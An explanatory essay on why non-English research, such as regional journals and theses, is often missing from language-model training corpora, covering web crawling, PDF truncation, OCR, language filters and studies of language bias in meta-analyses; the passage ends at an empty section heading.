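# Missing non-English scholarship and its effect on what language models know and value

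## How could research that a model never read change what it says?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this, and learns most of what it can state about the world, from an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the web. That collection leans towards English. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose copies of the web supply most open collections, acknowledged in December 2024 that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

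Scholars publish journal articles, theses, books and reports in Indonesian, Portuguese, Japanese, Arabic and many other languages. Some of this regional literature covers subjects that English sources barely discuss. A model trained without it might know less about a region, give wrong answers too confidently, or favour priorities that people there do not share. Each of these possible effects has to be tested, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

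Suppose agronomists at a university in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, spend two seasons growing a local rice variety on acid swampland. They find that farmers can halve the usual dose of lime without losing yield, provided they transplant the seedlings three weeks late. The method fails in one village, where the peat is deep. The university's journal posts their article on its website as a twelve-page PDF of 3 mebibytes (MiB, roughly a million bytes each), most of it field photographs. The English abstract gives the main result, but the warning about deep peat appears only in the Indonesian body.

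### From text to assistant

The pretraining corpus is the text a model first learns from, before any training on how to behave. During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of each document and adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Nobody enters facts by hand, so the model retains a fact only if storing it improved some of those predictions.

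*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining corpus and academic PDFs about 14%. Most developers disclose far less, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a given article was used to train a commercial model.

Developers count text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Owusu (2026) found a median length of 11,536 tokens in a sample of 100 papers from *Africa-Papers*, a collection of African research. The Olmo 3 pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, so one paper of that length would make up about two billionths of it.

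Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model first on example answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. This stage mostly shapes how a model answers, but it can also shape the opinions it expresses.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence in each, about seventy of them are correct. A model with no information about swampland rice could still be well calibrated, as long as its confidence on the subject were low.

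Value probing means giving a model survey questions, dilemmas or writing tasks and working out which values its answers express. A researcher might ask whether a village should prefer a secure harvest to a larger one. Both the wording of the question and the language it is asked in (the prompt language) can affect the result.

### Where the article can drop out

A web crawler may never reach the research. A web crawl is an automated copy of part of the public web, built by following links from a starting list of addresses. The PDF Association reports in *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available* that crawlers can't reach a very large number of PDFs, which are in private repositories or behind logins and data entry forms. Common Crawl has been trying to widen its starting list, and by September 2025 it had added over 4,700 non-English addresses from 67 contributors, according to its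 *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). That is few compared with the size of the web, although a single address can lead to many pages.

Even if the crawler reaches the PDF, it may store only the beginning. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first 1 MiB of any file, which would have cut the invented article to a third. After it raised the limit to 5 MiB, the share of truncated PDFs fell from 25.7% to 6.8%, according to Nagel and Vaughan, two of its engineers. Counting files understates the loss, because long files hold most of the text. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that the old limit had truncated 23% of the files but 63% of the text. Even the part that is kept may be unreadable, because the data needed to read the pages often lies beyond the cut. Two common extraction programs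 recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the text in the truncated files. These figures cover PDFs of every kind, so they are not loss rates for scholarship.

A complete file can still fail at text extraction. A PDF is a set of instructions for placing letters on a page, with no reliable record of columns or reading order, and a scanned page contains only a picture. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a corpus made entirely from PDFs, sent 369 million files to optical character recognition, software that reads text from images. Extraction succeeded for about 318 million of them, or 86%, compared with 99% of the 919 million files that did not need this software. A scanned thesis from 1985 is therefore more likely to be lost at this step than an article typed on a computer.

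The language filter comes next, and it keeps a document only if software assigns it to a wanted language with enough confidence. Many corpora want only English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl passed the English filter of the earlier FineWeb corpus, and the other 60% became the raw material for a multilingual successor. Ettinger and colleagues also kept only English when they processed 238 million academic PDFs for Olmo 3. An English filter would almost certainly remove the Kalimantan article, because eleven of its twelve pages are in Indonesian. Its English abstract might remain if the journal also displays it on a separate web page. The corpus would then contain the advice to halve the lime without the warning about peat.

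Even if the whole article is collected for a multilingual corpus, it could be removed by a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents for usefulness as training text. For a stricter edition of its PDF corpus, Hugging Face kept the top 10% of documents in each language, ranked by usefulness for school teaching. Few agronomists write up liming trials for use in schools, so their reports may score low. Simpler rules can also remove such reports. Ettinger and colleagues dropped academic PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and reports of field trials contain a lot of both.

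Finally, the article may stay in the corpus but have no detectable effect on the model because there is so much other text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the details a model could complete. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, and about 80% when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, training until each biography had appeared around 200 times barely helped. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because training favours whatever reduces prediction errors most, and learning common web text reduces them more than learning rare facts. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages do not apply to current systems, which are far larger. Rare facts probably still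 compete for capacity in those systems, though it is harder to say how severe the competition is for a minority language in a very large model.

### Absent, second-hand or seldom repeated

People often describe all of this as knowledge "missing from the training data", which runs together three situations with different remedies.

In one case, the finding is absent from the corpus in any language. The model can still produce an answer about lime, and the answer may be right. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. Lime's ability to counteract acidity is a systematic fact, but the suitability of a three-week delay for this variety is closer to an arbitrary one, so a model without the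 article would have to guess it.

In another case, the training data contains the finding only through English accounts of it, such as the abstract or a line in an international review. For *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a set of test questions covering 91 languages, annotators judged whether major English reference sources reliably document a fact or whether finding it usually takes native-language or specialised regional sources. Facts of the second kind are called region-embedded knowledge. English accounts can stand in for local ones, but mainly when there are many of them. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) deleted every mention of certain subjects from a Persian corpus and measured how many facts about them carried over from English. Accuracy stayed near its lowest level for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, a group that would include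 a liming trial from Kalimantan. It reached 46–51% for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million.

A model may also fail to learn a finding that appears in full in its training data but is rarely repeated. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. Accuracy for BLOOM, then one of the largest open models, rose from 25% with about ten such documents to above 55% with ten thousand. To test whether the documents were the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the model had already done badly on them.

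That last result suggests that loosening a filter may not fix the problem, since restoring one copy of the Kalimantan article could leave the model's knowledge unchanged. The questions were English trivia, so the result is only indirect evidence about scholarship, but the pattern also appears across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an earlier Olmo model through its training and found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, whatever the language. The model also learned some rare non-English facts by transfer from English, especially those involving names.

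*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models seldom err on frequently cited facts, such as Einstein's birthday, but are more likely to err on facts that appear only once in their training data. Its theory uses the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training documents. If 200 of 1,000 documents each state a fact found in no other document, the rate is 20%. A model whose output is calibrated to that data should then, correction terms aside, generate false statements at least 20% of the time. The result concerns arbitrary facts and a technical form of calibration, so it doesn't predict how confident a finished assistant will sound, but it does show why a model that matches its training data well can still get rare facts wrong.

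### The chain of claims

The argument that missing scholarship distorts models rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a literature exists in other languages and differs from the English one in its findings or priorities. The second is that much of that literature is missing from pretraining corpora. The third is that its absence changes what models know, how confident they are, or which values their answers express.

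A model that never read a piece of research might still have the same finding from an English source, infer it from general principles, or look it up, since many assistants can now search the web. Popular accounts tend not to separate missing research from its effects on a model. The subtitle of Aeon's *Holes in the web*, an essay from October 2025, states that much human knowledge is missing from the internet and that "by definition, generative AI is shockingly ignorant too". beSpacific's *Holes in the web*, an extract on a research blog, includes the essay's claim that the most popular models privilege dominant ways of knowing, typically Western and institutional ones. That may well be true, but the extract doesn't test it.

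Owusu's paper asserts every step from missing research to flawed model answers. It puts African scholarship at less than 0.5% of training text, but the abstract gives this as a share of all pretraining tokens and the introduction as a share of the academic part alone, which are very different quantities. From this figure, Owusu concludes that models make errors about tropical disease and steer African smallholders towards farming methods made for temperate climates. The paper outlines how to train models on the new collection and test them on medicine and farming, but it reports no results from doing so. Much of the collection is also in English, so even a good result would be evidence about missing regions more than missing languages.

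The effect on values is the hardest to trace. Suppose a model answers the question about secure versus larger harvests differently from most farmers in Kalimantan. Missing agronomy research could be a cause, but so could the predominance of English in ordinary web text or the preferences of the people who rated answers in post-training. The most direct way to separate these causes is an ablation, in which researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one kind of data. Here they would add Indonesian scholarship to one model's corpus and an equal amount of ordinary Indonesian web text to the other's. They would then ask both models about lime and peat, compare confidence with accuracy, and ask both the same value questions before and after post-training.

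## How much research is published in other languages, and does it say different things?

Between 68% and 96% of research articles from 2000 to 2020 are in English, depending on the database and on how carefully the articles' languages are checked. Some databases include only selected journals, while others include almost everything but rely on software to guess an article's language from its abstract.

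### Counting papers

*Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (Ebrahimi and Church, 2024) found that 85.11% of the abstracts it sampled from Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, were in English. The rest were in 50 other languages. French, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Indonesian together made up 10.37% of the total, and the other 45 languages made up less than 5%, which is still 1.32 million papers. These figures come from three large samples of Semantic Scholar as it stood in June 2023, with an average of 28.58 million abstracts per sample after filtering. The filtering removed abstracts that were very short or hard to classify, and those on which two language identification programs disagreed.

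There were about 478,000 abstracts in Indonesian but only 372 in Hindi, 345 in Swahili and 10 in Bengali. Many Indian and Bangladeshi scholars write in English, but Bengali has over 200 million speakers, so a count of ten probably reflects gaps in Semantic Scholar's coverage.

Counting abstracts also inflates the share of English, because most papers in other languages have an English title and abstract too. If the database stores the English version, the paper counts as English. The invented liming article from Kalimantan would very likely be counted this way. Ebrahimi and Church give a real example of a misleading record. Semantic Scholar listed a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard under an English title, and an English-only model generated a summary that described a five-year-old boy with encephalitis.

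Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, measured this error in another database. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research that uses software to identify an article's language from its abstract, or from its title if there is no abstract. Fourteen people checked 6,836 of its articles and established the language of 5,747. OpenAlex had labelled 75% of articles as English, but the corrected figure was about 68%. In Web of Science, a commercial index that selects its journals, 96.4% of articles were in English.

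Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex labelled about 5.5 million Chinese articles, 4 million Russian ones and 3.6 million Korean ones as English. It mostly made the opposite error with French and German, so the true shares of those languages were lower than the labels suggested. The 68% figure is approximate, because the checkers could not find every article and 19% of the documents were not research articles. Still, *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) reports the same kind of mislabelling among papers from China, Indonesia, France and South Korea. This mislabelling probably makes Ebrahimi and Church's 85% too high, though their method does not show by how much.

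The share of English has also been falling. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) combined OpenAlex's language labels with Dimensions, another large research database, to cover 87.6 million articles and conference papers. English fell from 93.86% of publications in 1990 to 85.51% in 2023. The yearly number of English papers grew more than fivefold in that time, but Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster. Indonesian rose from almost nothing to 2.69%, helped by a 2014 decree that required universities to make their publications openly available. French dropped to 1.05%.

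Some of this change comes from better indexing of journals that already existed. Pradier and colleagues also regard their figures as lower bounds on the share of other languages. The figures inherit OpenAlex's labelling errors, and the researchers matched the two databases by DOI, a permanent identifier that many journals cannot afford. More than half of the Latin American journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals lack any permanent identifier.

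### Journals outside the indexes

Much regional scholarship appears in journals that the best-known indexes leave out. In *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022) counted many of these journals without relying on an index. They used data from Open Journal Systems, free software for running an academic journal. Most installations send basic information back to the project that maintains the software. From this information, the researchers identified 25,671 journals that had published at least five items in 2020. The journals came from 136 countries and published in 60 languages, and 45% were in Indonesia.

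Web of Science covered 1.2% of these journals. Scopus, its main commercial rival, covered 5.7% according to the paper's abstract but 7.2% according to its results table. OpenAlex covered 63.8% and Google Scholar 88.3%.

Khanna and colleagues found only 1.0% and 1.4% of their journals on two lists of "predatory" journals, which take authors' money without reviewing papers properly. The indexes may still leave out the rest because of poor quality, since these lists cover only one kind of bad journal. The researchers also belong to the project that develops the software, so they have some interest in finding that the journals are good.

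Some of this literature is in English. About half of the journals published mainly in English, although that estimate is probably too high because it, too, relied on titles and abstracts. Adding the journals to a corpus would bring in a lot of regional research in English along with the research in Indonesian and Spanish.

Coverage is likely to improve. *Details of publications using software by the Public Knowledge Project*, a page describing the project's data, reports that over 52,000 journals use the software and that OpenAlex and Google Scholar are now taking in the list. Indexing makes an article easier to find but doesn't put its text into a training corpus.

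### How much of it reaches English readers

A finding published in Portuguese can still reach English readers if an English paper cites and describes it. Citations suggest this rarely happens. Of the 1.48 billion references that Pradier and colleagues examined, 98.89% pointed to documents in English. Even in the countries that publish least in English, such as Indonesia and Brazil, the figure was at least 92%.

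Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground* compares the 98.89% directly with English's 85% share of publications, but the two figures cover different sets of papers. The 85% is for 2023 alone, while the references come from papers published over the whole period from 1990, in which English had a larger share. Pradier and colleagues also had reference lists for only 54.8 million papers, and English papers were much more likely to have one. Since English papers mostly cite other English papers, this inflates the 98.89%. There is probably a real gap between the languages people publish in and the languages they cite, but it is smaller than those two numbers suggest.

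In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers*, Saier and Färber searched 39.7 million references from English papers in physics, mathematics and computer science for notes such as "(in Russian)", which authors add when the cited work isn't in English. Only 0.08% of references had one, and about two thirds of those were to Russian work. The method misses many citations to French or German work, because authors often give those titles untranslated and without a note.

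The humanities look very different. Saier and Färber cite a study by Kellsey and Knievel, which found that 21.3% of citations in four English-language journals in history, classics, linguistics and philosophy were to works in other languages. They also cite Kirchik and colleagues, who found that Russian publications made up 21% of Russian scholars' citations when they wrote for Russian-language journals, but only 10% when they wrote in English. So even scholars who know the local literature well cite less of it in their English papers.

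A low citation rate is hard to interpret, though. English-speaking physicists may cite little Russian work because they don't know about it, or because the same results are available in English. Someone has to read the papers to find out which.

### What the other papers cover

Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (2016) and found that 35.6% of 75,513 documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014 were not in English. For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (2021), Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages to search 419,679 non-English papers in 326 journals for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works.

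Amano and colleagues found 1,234 studies in languages other than English that met their criteria. A database compiled with the same criteria held 4,412 studies in English, so the other languages supplied about 22% of the combined total. When they divided the world into cells two degrees of latitude and longitude across, they found that the English studies took place in 952 cells and the others added 238 more, an increase of 25%. The non-English studies also covered species that no English study in the database did: 217 birds, 64 mammals and 9 amphibians. This raised the number of species with evidence by 32% for birds, 9% for mammals and 5% for amphibians. One Spanish-language study, for instance, tested whether guardian dogs reduce conflict between poor livestock farmers in northern Patagonia and carnivores such as the endangered Andean mountain cat.

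The extra studies were weaker on average. In 10 of the 16 languages, they used less robust designs than English studies, more often lacking a comparison site or data from before the conservation measure began. Studies in Spanish and Portuguese were about as robust as the English ones. A weak study may still be useful if it is the only one on a species. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* gives the example of Japan's endemic and threatened bats, about which most information exists only in Japanese.

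This is good evidence that the missing literature covers different places and species. It doesn't show that reading that literature would change anyone's general conclusions, since guardian dogs might work in Patagonia just as they do elsewhere.

### Does leaving it out change the answer?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, called a pooled effect size. Researchers can leave out the studies in one language and see whether the average changes.

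In *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) compared ecological studies published in English and Japanese. They found 40 articles containing ecological meta-analyses by teams with at least one member at a Japanese institution. These teams could presumably read Japanese, but 36 of the articles included only English studies. Three had searched in both languages, and these provided four meta-analyses with enough data to compare.

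The clearest shift was in a meta-analysis of what happens to wildlife when farmers abandon rice fields. The English studies alone suggested that biodiversity increases, while the Japanese studies, and all the studies together, suggested that it declines. All the studies took place in Japan, but every estimate for amphibians and fish, and 90% of those for plants, came from a Japanese-language study. These are the groups that abandonment has harmed most in Japan's traditional farmland. Once Konno and colleagues allowed for the species or the type of landscape, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. Even if every English paper was sound, reading only those papers would have given the wrong overall direction.

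In a second meta-analysis, on how light affects the lifespan of leaves, the average effect was 23% stronger in English-language studies than in Japanese-language ones. This difference remained after allowing for plant family, country and method. Konno and colleagues suggest that authors may send weaker results to Japanese journals because they expect international journals to reject them.

The other two meta-analyses, both on forest thinning, showed no significant difference in the main test. One of them did show a difference among the estimates that reported a standard deviation, but the Japanese studies had the larger effects. Four meta-analyses are very few, and the tests treated several estimates from the same study as independent, which makes a false positive more likely. The rice-field result is persuasive mainly because it has such a plain explanation.

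Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer. Konno and colleagues summarise earlier findings that positive or statistically significant results are more likely to appear in English than in other languages. A doctor who read only English would then overestimate how well treatments work.

*Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* found that, across 14 meta-analyses, studies in other languages reported effects that were on average about 0.3 standard deviations larger than those in English studies. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 larger to 0.05 smaller, so the data are compatible with no difference. Leaving out the studies in other languages made the pooled effect much smaller in some of the meta-analyses, but in four of the 14 the English studies had the larger effects.

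Leaving out non-English papers can shift results in either direction, so no standard adjustment can correct for it. Konno and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in ecology than in medicine, because a drug trial concerns one species under controlled conditions, while an ecological result can depend on the animal, the soil and the landscape. All these tests examine the scholarship itself and what human reviewers would conclude from it. They show that missing papers could mislead a language model, but not that they do.

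### Where English is a poor substitute

Konno and colleagues give several reasons why a Japanese ecologist might publish in Japanese. International journals favor widely applicable results and may reject a study as too local. The policymakers and practitioners who could use the work may not read English. Japan's learned societies have their own journals, and checking a paper's English costs money. If these reasons hold elsewhere, researchers are publishing their general findings in English journals and their local ones in their own languages.

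On this reasoning, English-language research should be a good substitute for work in other languages in physics or mathematics, where results are the same everywhere and most researchers already publish in English. It should be a poor substitute in law and local history, since a commentary on Indonesian land law or a study of one town's archives has few readers abroad. Agriculture and public health probably fall in between, since they mix general findings with local ones, as the liming article does. For instance, a vaccine trial may apply worldwide, while a study of why rural clinics run out of the vaccine may apply only to one country's health system.

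This is an inference from researchers' incentives, because none of these studies measured how much of each field's literature has an English equivalent. The available statistics are too coarse to settle it. Pradier and colleagues sort research into three broad groups. They put agriculture with physics and computing, in a group that is almost entirely English. They put law and history with economics and management, in a group that is 91.33% English, or 89.91% in the version published in 2026, according to Research Information.

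Citations show better how far a field depends on work in its own language. In French-language journals in the social sciences and humanities, English works typically make up only a little over half of the references. Portuguese and Indonesian journals have their own networks in every field, including medicine and the natural sciences. Medicine and health sciences also account for 15% of the journals that Khanna and colleagues counted.

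A field that publishes almost entirely in English today may still have an older literature in other languages. *Lost in Non-Translation* (Robakiewicz, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.5% of geoscience papers indexed in Web of Science between 2006 and 2015 were in English. Much of the work from before the 1970s was in other languages. In 1967, for example, the geologist Ivan Chumakov described in Russian an ancient gorge buried beneath the Aswan High Dam in Egypt. English-speaking geologists knew almost nothing about the gorge until they came across his work by chance through a deep-sea drilling project.

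Axios' *The science that isn't seen because it's not in English* describes a search for research on climate change in Africa. Most of the Portuguese-language work it found on Portuguese-speaking countries was in student dissertations and doctoral theses. The researchers tracked 11 of the doctoral theses, which co-author Michelle North called "essentially invisible to standard literature reviews".

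## Do web crawls reach regional journals, theses and repositories?

A thesis that literature reviews miss could still be in a training corpus, because crawlers find pages by following links rather than by searching databases for keywords. A crawler can download an obscure thesis as long as some link leads to it and the crawler hasn't already reached its page quota for that website.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

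Common Crawl starts from a list of domains, the registered names that an organisation's websites share. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute donated 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world to widen the list.

The crawler downloads only some of the addresses it finds. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained the selection rule in a forum thread, Stegrell's *Mixture of questions* (2023). Each domain has a rank based on harmonic centrality, and the rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. Harmonic centrality measures how easily links lead to a domain from the rest of the web. Each domain that links to it directly adds 1 to its score, each domain two links away adds 1/2, each one three links away adds 1/3, and so on. A large international publisher scores very well, while a university in Kalimantan that few foreign websites link to would score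 much lower.

The crawler also limits how many pages it takes from each domain and from each host (a single website within a domain). According to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, another thread on the forum, it takes the highest-scoring addresses first and skips the rest once it reaches the limit. Universities host many regional journals on their own domains, so journal articles probably share a limit with course pages and campus news.

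The March 2025 crawl collected 2.74 billion pages from 46.7 million hosts, an average of about 59 pages per host (Vaughan, 2025, *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). A journal with twenty years of back issues has far more pages than that. But coverage builds up over time. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so an article missing from one month's crawl may be in an earlier one, and a corpus such as FineWeb2 combines almost a hundred crawls.

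This makes it hard to say how much of any website the collection contains, as Common Crawl (2026) acknowledges. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) warned that the collection isn't representative of the web, because it favours domains with many links to them and so is more likely to leave out those of digitally marginalised communities.

The best estimate of what a crawl misses on academic websites comes from the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites that is separate from Common Crawl. Each crawl starts from about 150 universities and stops after roughly 100 million records. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates how complete these crawls were by comparing them with one another, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch.

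If each crawl captures a share c of the available addresses, and a share α of addresses survives each year, an address from one crawl should reappear in a crawl t years later with probability c × α^t. Paris and colleagues fitted this formula to 15 crawls from 2013 to 2021 and found that α was about 0.73 and c about 0.46. Two crawls made a year apart would share about 34% of their addresses.

So even a crawler devoted to one country's universities missed more than half of the addresses it could have reached. Some of those would have been duplicates or trivial pages, but the coverage estimate also assumes that each crawl is close to a random sample. If the crawler kept returning to the same pages, the crawls would overlap more and the estimate would be too high.

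### PDFs that nobody opened

Journals and repositories usually provide full texts as PDFs, which make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's files, according to Hugging Face. For years, most developers ignored those PDFs. Common Crawl publishes a plain-text edition of each crawl, but it extracts the text from HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. Other open corpora also came almost entirely from HTML.

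For an article available only as a PDF, this was probably a bigger obstacle than any size limit. Even if the crawler had stored the complete file, the corpus would not have included it. At most, the corpus would have included the title and abstract from the article's page on the journal's website.

### What the size limit removes

Developers who do open the PDFs find that many are incomplete. Foppiano could measure how much text the old 1 MiB limit removed because the study used PDFs from a 2021 collection whose makers had downloaded the truncated files again in full.

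The limit affected less than a quarter of the files but 63.08% of the text, because long files contain most of the text. Files of more than 50 pages made up 5.00% of the collection and contained 53.53% of the text, while files of three pages or fewer made up 46.2% and contained 6.46%. Truncation probably affects theses more than journal articles, because theses and books usually run to more than 50 pages and articles usually don't. An article full of photographs can also exceed the limit, as the liming article does.

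Foppiano then cut the long files at 1 MiB and ran two common extraction programs on the fragments. PyMuPDF, which can rebuild a damaged file's index, opened 98.9% of the fragments, but 72.4% of them produced no text. The other, PDFium, failed to open 96.7% of the fragments. A developer who used PyMuPDF and counted only error messages would hardly notice the problem. Optical character recognition (OCR) can't help either, because software can't make an image of a page that isn't in the fragment.

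Truncated files hold 63.08% of the text in the collection. PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of that text, so about 56% of the collection's text is lost (63.08% × (1 − 0.114)). PDFium recovered 1.4%, so about 62% is lost (63.08% × (1 − 0.014)).

The present 5 MiB limit would have truncated only 5.94% of the same files, but those files hold 30.19% of the text. From fragments of that size, PyMuPDF recovered 13.2% of the text and PDFium 2.4%. By the same calculation, the loss would be roughly 26% to 29%, so the March 2025 change prevented about half of the loss. Further increases would help less and less, because most of the remaining text is in files much larger than 5 MiB. Foppiano, of Common Crawl, recommends a separate policy for downloading large PDFs.

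These figures come from one crawl, and the estimate for 5 MiB applies the new limit to files from 2021. Foppiano did not break the results down by language or genre, so they don't show how much Indonesian or Portuguese scholarship the limit removed. The text counts also leave out scanned pages, because the software ran with OCR switched off. Scanned files tend to be large, so an old thesis may be more likely to lose its text than these averages suggest.

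### Downloading the files again

A developer can avoid the damage by downloading the truncated files again from their original addresses. Hugging Face did this for its FinePDFs corpus and retrieved 162 million of the 303 million files on its list, or about 53%. Of those, 137 million were usable PDFs. The success rate was much lower for older crawls because many of the links were dead.

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) measured the same decay on German university websites. In August 2026 they tried to download a sample of documents that the German Academic Web had archived. They succeeded with 83% of the PDFs from the June 2025 crawl but only 18% of those from February 2013. Some downloads failed because websites now exclude crawlers, so not every file they couldn't download has disappeared. But a developer who starts collecting today will find much less of the older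 scholarship than one who started in 2013. Where a journal has closed its website, a truncated copy in Common Crawl could be the only one left on the open web.

### Reading scans and other scripts

OCR is expensive, so Hugging Face used it only on PDFs that a small classifier had identified as scans. The classifier scored 0.71 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of scans it caught with the share of flagged PDFs that really were scans. Scans it missed went to software that reads only the text stored in the file, and scans often have none.

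The text that OCR produces may be wrong. Hugging Face noticed that RolmOCR, the model it used, sometimes invented fluent English paragraphs when given a blank page or a picture. This happened on about 0.1% of pages, and Hugging Face removed the ones it found.

OCR accuracy depends heavily on the writing system. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on images of sentences in 158 scripts. RolmOCR transcribed 89.6% of the sentences in the Latin alphabet with at most five errors per hundred characters, and 61.8% of those in nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Thai. For the remaining 148 scripts, its figure was 0.2%, and the best model's was 7.7%. Many of those scripts are historical, but they also include Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use today.

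The models rarely returned blank output for these images. They tended to produce text in a script they could handle, so a Gujarati sentence might come out in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A corpus could then contain text that looks like Hindi but corresponds to nothing in the original document, which may be worse than losing the document.

Results on real documents are less bleak, at least for the better-supported languages. *MORE* (2026) tested models on pages from web PDFs in 149 languages, scoring how closely each transcription matched the original. The model with the best overall score reached 95 out of 100 for languages in the Latin alphabet, 85 for those in Arabic script and 72 for a group that includes Indian languages, Thai and Lao. Tencent, which employs all the researchers, made that model. These scores are higher partly because mostly correct transcriptions earn credit.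 Tables, which often contain the results of field trials, were harder than running text, and no model scored much above 80 on them.

A scanned thesis in Indonesian has a good chance of being read accurately by OCR. *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 languages and found that scores were 14.0% lower on average for non-Latin scripts and 17.8% lower for photographed pages. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, and the best model scored 91.5 on it, slightly above its 90.6 for English. OCR is therefore a serious obstacle for scanned research in Khmer or Sinhala, but a fairly small one for Indonesian, Portuguese or Turkish. A PDF in any of these languages doesn't need OCR if it already contains usable text.

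### An audit of German universities

Idahl and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether open corpora contain non-English academic text. They processed 26 crawls of the German Academic Web, made between October 2012 and June 2025. They extracted the text from web pages, ran OCR on every distinct PDF and removed exact duplicates, which left 122 million documents with 314 billion tokens.

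They then looked for the German documents in three open corpora: the German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs, and German Commons, a collection of openly licensed text. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and used a fast approximate method to find documents that shared many of them. They found no likely match for 88% of the documents, but did find one for 11% of the web pages and 18% of the PDFs.

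The approximate method can miss real matches, and many of the matches that Idahl and colleagues sampled fell below the intended level of similarity. But these errors seem unlikely to overturn a figure as high as 88%. Most of what German universities have put online since 2012 is probably not in these corpora.

Because FineWeb2 and FinePDFs are finished corpora, the result doesn't show whether Common Crawl never visited a missing document's page or a later filter removed the document. The 88% figure also weights all documents equally, so a list of office hours counts as much as a doctoral thesis.

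The comparison of research text is therefore more useful. Idahl and colleagues used a small language model to label the documents, then counted the tokens in those labelled as academic research. The German part of their collection had 87.6 billion such tokens. The German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs together had 64.9 billion, although they are almost five times as large overall.

The university archive's advantage comes entirely from web pages, where it had 53.6 billion tokens of research text against 22.3 billion in FineWeb2. It had less text from PDFs, with 34.0 billion tokens against 42.6 billion in FinePDFs. Since articles and theses are usually PDFs, the broad crawl may have collected more of them in German than the specialised one.

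Even the archive's lead on web pages depends on including documents whose language the identification software was unsure about. With a stricter cut-off, the archive's total for academic or scientific text fell to 26.1 billion tokens, slightly below the 27.4 billion in FineWeb2. But at cut-offs closer to those of the open corpora, about 83% of the archive's German documents still had no likely match in the corpus of the same format. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the open corpora lack a great deal of German academic text, but less certain that they contain less of it than the universities' own websites.

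The labels add some uncertainty because Idahl and colleagues did not check them against human judgements for this collection. They used the same labelling model on every corpus, though, so its errors may partly cancel out when the corpora are compared. A bigger problem is that the German Academic Web stopped crawling e-learning systems and some repositories during the years of collection. University repositories hold many theses, so the audit provides the least evidence on some of the material most relevant here.

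Some evidence suggests that broad crawls do reach repositories. Hugging Face found Czech and Dutch university repositories among the largest sources of non-English text in FinePDFs, and was surprised that the Czech ones ranked so high. A repository that is easy to crawl can evidently supply a lot of text, even in a language with relatively few speakers.

German is one of the languages with the most text available. The German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs contain 516 billion tokens, and German universities are rich and well linked to the rest of the web. Coverage of Indonesian or Swahili scholarship could well be worse, because fewer links lead to it. Confirming that would require a similar archive of university websites in countries where those languages are spoken.

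### Repositories that close their doors

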